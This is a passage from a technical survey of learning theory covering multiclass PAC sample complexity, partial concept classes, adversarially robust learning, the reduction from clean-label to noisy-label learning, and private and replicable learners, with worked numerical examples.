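In the agnostic setting, both dimensions matter. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) gave nearly matching upper and lower bounds, and with Pabbaraju's result they become

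d_DS/ε + (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, where d_N is the Natarajan dimension. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) explains the split. The DS dimension controls whether the learner's shortlist contains the correct label at all, and the Natarajan dimension controls the cost of choosing from the shortlist. If d_DS is 1,000 and d_N is 10, the two contribute equally at an accuracy of 1%, and the Natarajan term dominates at finer accuracies.

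### Sample compression and the search for a successor to ERM

Sample compression is another way to prove that a learner works. A compression scheme keeps only k of the n examples and uses a fixed procedure to reconstruct from them a hypothesis that labels the whole sample correctly. The other n − k examples act as a test set, and a union bound over the choices of k examples accounts for the kept examples having been picked after seeing the data. For the set-naming class, the scheme keeps one example labeled with a name, or nothing if all the labels are stars. With 1,000 examples, there are 1,001 choices, and the error is at most about 1% with 95% confidence.

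In binary classification, every learnable class has a sample compression scheme whose size k depends only on the VC dimension. Pabbaraju's *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (2023) proved that in multiclass classification, k cannot always be bounded by the DS dimension d alone. For some classes k must grow with the sample size n, but it never has to grow faster than d·log n, up to a constant factor.

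The one-inclusion learner works for every learnable class but is cumbersome, since it needs a new graph for each prediction. In 2024, Asilis and colleagues asked whether a simpler method, local regularisation, could replace ERM. It scores every hypothesis at every input before seeing any data, then predicts at each input with the lowest-scoring hypothesis there that fits the sample. Hou (2026), in *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability*, answered no. In Hou's counterexample, each input lists the results of a tournament in which every player plays every other, and each hypothesis picks two players and outputs the winner of their match. This class is easy to learn because the learner can output the only name it has seen until a second appears, which identifies the pair.

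Fixed scores fail because tournaments contain cycles. Suppose v beats u, u beats w and w beats v. If every training label was v, the learner should prefer the pair {u, v} to {v, w}, because v lost to w. If every label was w, it should prefer {v, w} to {u, w}, and if every label was u, it should prefer {u, w} to {u, v}. No ranking can satisfy all three preferences. In a random tournament, a quarter of all triples are cycles. The error Hou proves is only about 0.4%, but no sample size reliably brings it below that level for every distribution. His result does not cover scores that may depend on the unlabelled training inputs.

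### Rules that are undefined on some inputs

A binary problem can behave in the same way if its rules may leave some inputs unlabelled. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, study rules that label each input 0, 1 or undefined. The data must come only from inputs where the target is defined, and an undefined prediction counts as a mistake. Classes of such rules can express assumptions about the data that ordinary classes can't. For example, a linear separator with margin γ is undefined within a distance γ of its boundary, so assuming the target is such a rule means assuming no data lie there.

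The VC dimension is defined as before, except that patterns with undefined labels don't count. For inputs of length at most 1, linear separators with margin γ have a VC dimension of at most about 1/γ², however many coordinates there are. With γ = 0.1 and a million coordinates, this bound is about 100, whereas the class of all half-spaces has a VC dimension of 1,000,001.

A partial class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, but uniform convergence doesn't explain why. Suppose a class contains every rule that assigns the label 0 to exactly 5,000 of 10,000 inputs and is undefined on the rest. Its VC dimension is zero, and a learner that always answers 0 is right without seeing any data. But for any 100 examples, some rule fits them all and is undefined on at least 98% of the inputs where the target is defined. Proper learners fail here for the same reason they fail on the half-size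 sets.

Filling in a partial class's undefined labels does not always make the usual theory applicable. Alon and colleagues found a partial class of VC dimension 1 for which every such completion has infinite VC dimension. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) gives a learnable class whose completions also all have infinite VC dimension. It can be learned even when an adversary chooses the examples one at a time. Alon and colleagues also showed that for some partial classes of VC dimension 1, ERM over any class of fully defined rules can fail, and any successful learner with fully defined outputs must draw them from a set of infinite VC dimension. That set combines the learner's outputs across all distributions, so algorithm-dependent uniform convergence could still hold on each distribution separately.

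Alon and colleagues combined sample compression with a one-inclusion graph to learn these partial classes. Aden-Ali and colleagues later showed that the graph alone is enough if the learner removes every pattern with an undefined label and takes the same majority vote. The error bound is again 9.64 × (d + ln(2/δ))/n, where d is now the VC dimension of the partial class. For linear separation with a margin of 0.1, about 20,000 examples guarantee at most 5% error with 95% confidence, even with a million coordinates.

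### Withstanding altered inputs

Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a trained network misclassify it. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) studies learners that must withstand such changes. An adversary may replace each input x with any member of a set U(x), such as all images in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in x by at most a fixed amount. The robust error of a hypothesis is the probability, over a random x, that it mislabels at least one member of U(x). The adversary does not alter the training examples.

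The usual method is robust ERM, which minimises the share of training examples that the adversary could get mislabelled. Montasser and colleagues note that all earlier guarantees they knew of relied on uniform convergence of the robust error, and they show that this convergence can fail for a class of VC dimension 1. One such class uses 10,000 inputs whose sets U(x) do not overlap. For each subset of these inputs, the class includes a hypothesis that answers + everywhere except at one point near each input in the subset. No two hypotheses share any of these exceptional points, so the VC dimension is at most 1.

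Suppose the 10,000 inputs are equally likely and the correct label is always +. Every hypothesis in the class then has an ordinary error of zero. But on a sample of 100, the hypothesis with an exception near every unseen input has an empirical robust error of zero and a true robust error of at least 99%. These error rates match those of the set-naming class, with exceptions in place of names.

If we keep only the hypotheses with exactly 5,000 exceptions, proper learners fail as they did with the half-size sets, although always answering + is perfectly robust. Montasser and colleagues proved that for any sample size there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner fails for some distribution. Some hypothesis in the class has no robust error on that distribution, but the learner's robust error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

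They also proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the learner may output a predictor outside the class. Their learner runs robust ERM on small parts of the sample and combines the resulting predictors by majority vote. A compression argument bounds the error of the vote. The number of examples this takes can be exponential in the VC dimension. If the adversary has only k possible alterations for each input, the number of examples grows roughly like the logarithm of k.

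## Learning from noisy labels without uniform convergence

People who label data make mistakes, so often no hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly. In nearly every model studied, a class that is learnable from clean labels (the realizable setting) is also learnable from noisy ones (the agnostic setting). The classical proof, for binary classification, shows that both are equivalent to uniform convergence. But classes learnable from clean labels are also learnable from noisy ones in settings where uniform convergence can fail, such as those with known input distributions, very many labels, or rules that are defined on only some inputs. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, Hopkins and colleagues explain this pattern with a direct reduction that turns a learner for clean labels into one for noisy labels.

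### Trying every labelling

Suppose an algorithm A learns H from clean labels, and needs m examples for accuracy ε/2 and confidence 1 − δ/2. The reduction has three steps:

1. Draw m inputs without labels and, separately, n labelled examples.
2. Run A on the m inputs once for every way that H can label them, and collect the outputs in a list C.
3. Return the member of C that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

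To see why this works, let h* be the best hypothesis in H. One of the labellings in step 2 comes from h*. On that run A receives a clean sample, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 it returns a hypothesis c that disagrees with h* on at most an ε/2 fraction of inputs. Since c can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, T(c) ≤ T(h*) + ε/2.

The learner doesn't know which run produced c, but C is finite and does not depend on the labelled examples. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, all empirical errors in C are within ε/4 of the true errors, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, once

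n ≥ (8/ε²) × ln( 4|C|/δ )

The three-line argument for ERM then puts the returned hypothesis within ε/2 of c, and so within ε of h*.

Only step 3 uses uniform convergence, and only over the list C. With two labels, C has at most 2ᵐ members, so n is of order (m + ln(1/δ))/ε². If H has finite VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma reduces this to (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε², which is the usual agnostic sample size apart from the factor ln(1/ε).

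The proof requires only that A succeed on the input distribution. It therefore applies to learning over any family of distributions, and it also covers the noisy strings, where uniform estimation fails. For the finite-sets class under a known distribution, C has only two members.

### Four candidates for a cut-off

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 10, equally likely, and H contains the threshold rules, which output 1 for inputs at or above some cut-off and 0 below it. The best cut-off is 6, but each label is wrong with probability 10%. The learning algorithm A uses the smallest input labelled 1 as its cut-off, or outputs 0 everywhere if no input is labelled 1.

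Suppose the unlabelled inputs are 3, 5 and 8. Threshold rules allow four of the eight possible labellings. Suppose also that the labelled sample contains each number once and only the label of 2 is wrong.

| Labels tried for 3, 5, 8 | Output of A | Mistakes on the ten labelled examples | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 everywhere | 6 | 50% |
| 0, 0, 1 | cut-off 8 | 3 | 26% |
| 0, 1, 1 | cut-off 5 | 2 | 18% |
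| 1, 1, 1 | cut-off 3 | 4 | 34% |

The best rule's labelling is 0, 0, 1, which leads to cut-off 8. Step 3 finds a better candidate, cut-off 5, with a true error 8 percentage points above the lowest possible. If A had run directly on the ten noisy examples, it would have returned cut-off 2, with a true error of 42%. More data would not help, because the input 1 would eventually receive a wrong label too, and the error would rise to 50%.

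For thresholds on the real line, 72 unlabelled inputs and about 6,900 labelled examples are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the best rule at 95% confidence. The unlabelled inputs produce at most 73 candidate rules, and the formula gives a sufficient number of labelled examples for choosing among them.

### A near match for each hypothesis

Hopkins and colleagues call the list C a non-uniform cover. For any hypothesis in H fixed in advance, C probably contains a near match, but it need not contain near matches for all hypotheses in H at once. This is enough because the distribution of the data determines h* before the learner draws any inputs.

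The difference shows up in a class H that contains the hypothesis that always answers 0 and, for each whole number, a hypothesis that answers 1 only on that number. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over 1,000 unknown numbers, and we want matches closer than 0.001. A hypothesis that answers 1 on one of those numbers is at least 0.001 away from every other hypothesis in H. The list must therefore include that hypothesis itself, which requires seeing its number. Any given number appears among 3,000 random inputs with a probability of about 95%, but about 50 of the 1,000 numbers will still be missing. Seeing all of them with 95% probability takes about 9,900 inputs.

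Hopkins and colleagues use a family of such distributions to prove that a uniform cover, which covers all hypotheses at once, can require about ln(1/ε) times as many inputs as a non-uniform one, at least if the cover contains only members of H. They also turn a non-uniform cover into a uniform one by making A's failure probability small enough for a union bound over a finite cover. A learner can therefore build a uniform cover from unlabelled inputs even for classes that violate uniform convergence.

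### Changing the steps

Step 3 only has to choose from a finite list, so any other method that works for finite classes can replace it. Hopkins and colleagues draw from this a principle they call property generalisation. If learners can have some property, such as noise tolerance, on every finite class, then some version of it should extend to every learnable class. They call this "a guide, not a theorem", because many properties extend only in a weaker form or after changes to the steps.

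Step 2 must change for partial rules, because the best rule may be undefined on some of the inputs, and A then has no guarantee on them. The new step runs A on every labelling of every subset of the unlabelled inputs, since one subset contains exactly those where the best rule is defined. Each input is either left out or labelled 0 or 1, so there are at most 3ᵐ candidates instead of 2ᵐ, and the logarithm of this bound is only about 1.6 times larger. The same change works for robust learning, where the best rule may fail to withstand alterations of some inputs.

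Trying subsets also helps when someone replaces a fraction of the examples with arbitrary ones. The learner can tolerate any fraction below ε/(1 + ε), about 9% for ε = 0.1, and for most classes no learner can tolerate more. Deleting examples can do more harm. The family of distributions that has small covers but no learner becomes learnable if each distribution has a small probability of producing a special input that identifies it, because the learner soon sees that input. If someone deletes those inputs from the sample, the learner faces the original unlearnable problem again.

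The reduction also works for other losses when the number of labels is finite and only a correct answer has zero loss. If the loss is a kind of distance that obeys the triangle inequality up to a factor c, the learner can get within ε of c times the lowest loss. For some such losses, no smaller multiple is possible.

### Where clean labels give too much away

When there are infinitely many possible labels, a class can be learnable from clean labels but not from noisy ones. In an example by Hopkins and colleagues, each hypothesis is built from a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number, with only finitely many 1s. The hypothesis equals f plus a constant between 0 and 1 whose binary digits encode f. A single clean label reveals the constant and therefore the whole function.

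Now suppose that f is 0 on the first 19 numbers, so that the constant is below two millionths, and that someone rounds the labels to whole numbers. The hypothesis is still within two millionths of every label, but the labels no longer contain the code, so the learner has to guess arbitrary yes-or-no labels wherever it has no example. Hopkins and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a version of the class with rounded labels be learnable. For bounded losses that behave like distances, they prove that this condition is equivalent to learnability from noisy labels, up to the factor c.

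Classification with infinitely many labels poses a separate difficulty, because step 2 may produce an infinite list. David, Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that, in this setting, a class is learnable from noisy labels exactly when it is learnable from clean ones, but their proof used sample compression.

### Running time

The reduction uses fewer examples but more computation. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a VC dimension of 20, the Sauer–Shelah upper bound on the number of runs of A is about 5 × 10⁴². No general reduction can be fast unless P = NP, because half-spaces are easy to learn from clean labels, but finding a nearly optimal half-space from noisy labels is NP-hard.

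A similar method for online learning, where examples arrive one at a time, has the same problem. As *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) describes, the method simulates one "expert" for every set of up to M rounds, out of T, in which the clean-label learner might make a mistake. With T = 1,000 and M = 10, that is about 3 × 10²³ experts.

### What noise does to the learning rate

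The 1/ε² in the labelled sample size is unavoidable, even for a learner that knows the input distribution. This is because the classical lower bound of order √(d/n) on the excess error uses a single input distribution, as Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) point out in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*. The rate improves if the learner may settle for an error of (1 + λ) times the best, for some fixed λ above 0. The excess over that target then falls like 1/n for every infinite class of finite VC dimension.

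This is because two hypotheses differ in error only on the inputs where they disagree. If one hypothesis has more than (1 + λ) times the error of the best one, the best one must be wrong on less than 1/(2 + λ) of those inputs. For λ = 0.1, that limit is 47.6%. Since the limit is a fixed distance below one half, a fixed number of those inputs is enough to tell the two hypotheses apart with a given confidence. At λ = 0, the share can be arbitrarily close to one half, and the gap to the lowest error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, even with only two hypotheses.

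Their learner considers every subset of a labelled sample that some hypothesis in H fits perfectly. For each subset, it narrows H to the hypotheses that fit it and trains a candidate within that narrower class. A good hypothesis makes few mistakes, so a small random subset probably contains none of them, in which case the narrower class still includes that hypothesis. The learner then uses fresh data to choose among the candidates.

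### Privacy, where uniform convergence is not enough

A learner is differentially private with parameter α if changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^α. For a finite list of candidates, the exponential mechanism achieves this by choosing one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−αk/2), where k is the number of mistakes the candidate makes. With α = 1, a candidate with 20 more mistakes than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen.

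Using this mechanism in step 3 protects the privacy of the labelled examples but not of the unlabelled inputs, which determine the list. The resulting learner is semi-private because those inputs must be public. For VC dimension d, Hopkins and colleagues show that about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε public inputs suffice. Earlier work covered all hypotheses at once, and its bound multiplied d by an extra factor of ln(1/ε). For fixed d and δ, the new bound matches a known lower bound for every class that has no fully private learner.

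Thresholds on the real line are such a class. Their VC dimension is 1, so uniform convergence holds for every distribution, and ERM learns them easily. But Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in 2019 that a class is privately learnable only if its Littlestone trees have bounded depth, even if the learner may violate privacy with a small probability. Thresholds have trees of every finite depth, both on the real line and on the whole numbers, so they cannot be learned privately on either. Unlike the obstacles in the earlier sections, this one comes from the privacy requirement. Uniform convergence ensures that the empirical errors are accurate, but privacy limits how closely the learner's choice may depend on them.

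Private learning is possible for thresholds on the numbers from 0 to N, and the known sample size grows like a power of log* N, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of N to get down to 1. For N = 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, log* N is only 5. But log* N has no upper limit, so no fixed sample size is enough for all N.

### Private and replicable learners for noisy labels

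Hopkins and colleagues left open whether a fully private learner for clean labels can be turned into one for noisy labels without uniform convergence. In *Stability is Stable*, Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) used replicability to solve this for finite domains. A learner is replicable if two runs on independent samples, with the same random bits, probably return exactly the same hypothesis. Private learners can be converted into replicable ones and vice versa, and either conversion at most roughly squares the sample size.

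Their replicable version of the reduction builds many lists from fresh samples, drops the candidates with too many mistakes, and returns a hypothesis that appears in many of the lists. Such a hypothesis exists because A is replicable, so it usually gives the same output whenever it runs on the labels of h*. If the private learner for clean labels needs n examples, the bound for noisy labels is about n⁶/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, although it is much lower for classes that allow few labellings.

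Under arbitrary distributions, moving from clean to noisy labels takes fewer additional examples. In *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, Li, Wang and Ye (2025) use only about d/ε² additional examples for any α up to 1, so privacy substantially increases the number of examples only in the clean-label part. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) extends its learner to noisy labels with a private reduction, but the number of additional examples still includes a term of about d/(εα), which grows as the privacy requirement tightens. Both sample counts depend on the VC dimension, so neither result helps with classes of infinite VC dimension that are learnable only over a restricted family of distributions.

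Thresholds on the real line have no replicable learner either. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) shows that every class of finite VC dimension d has a replicable learner if the two runs share about d/ε unlabelled inputs. Each run also needs about d²/ε² labelled examples, and the square of d is unavoidable. If the two runs only have to agree on most inputs, they need no shared inputs, and about d/ε² + 1/ε⁴ labelled examples suffice. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the number of labelled examples from a million to 20,000.
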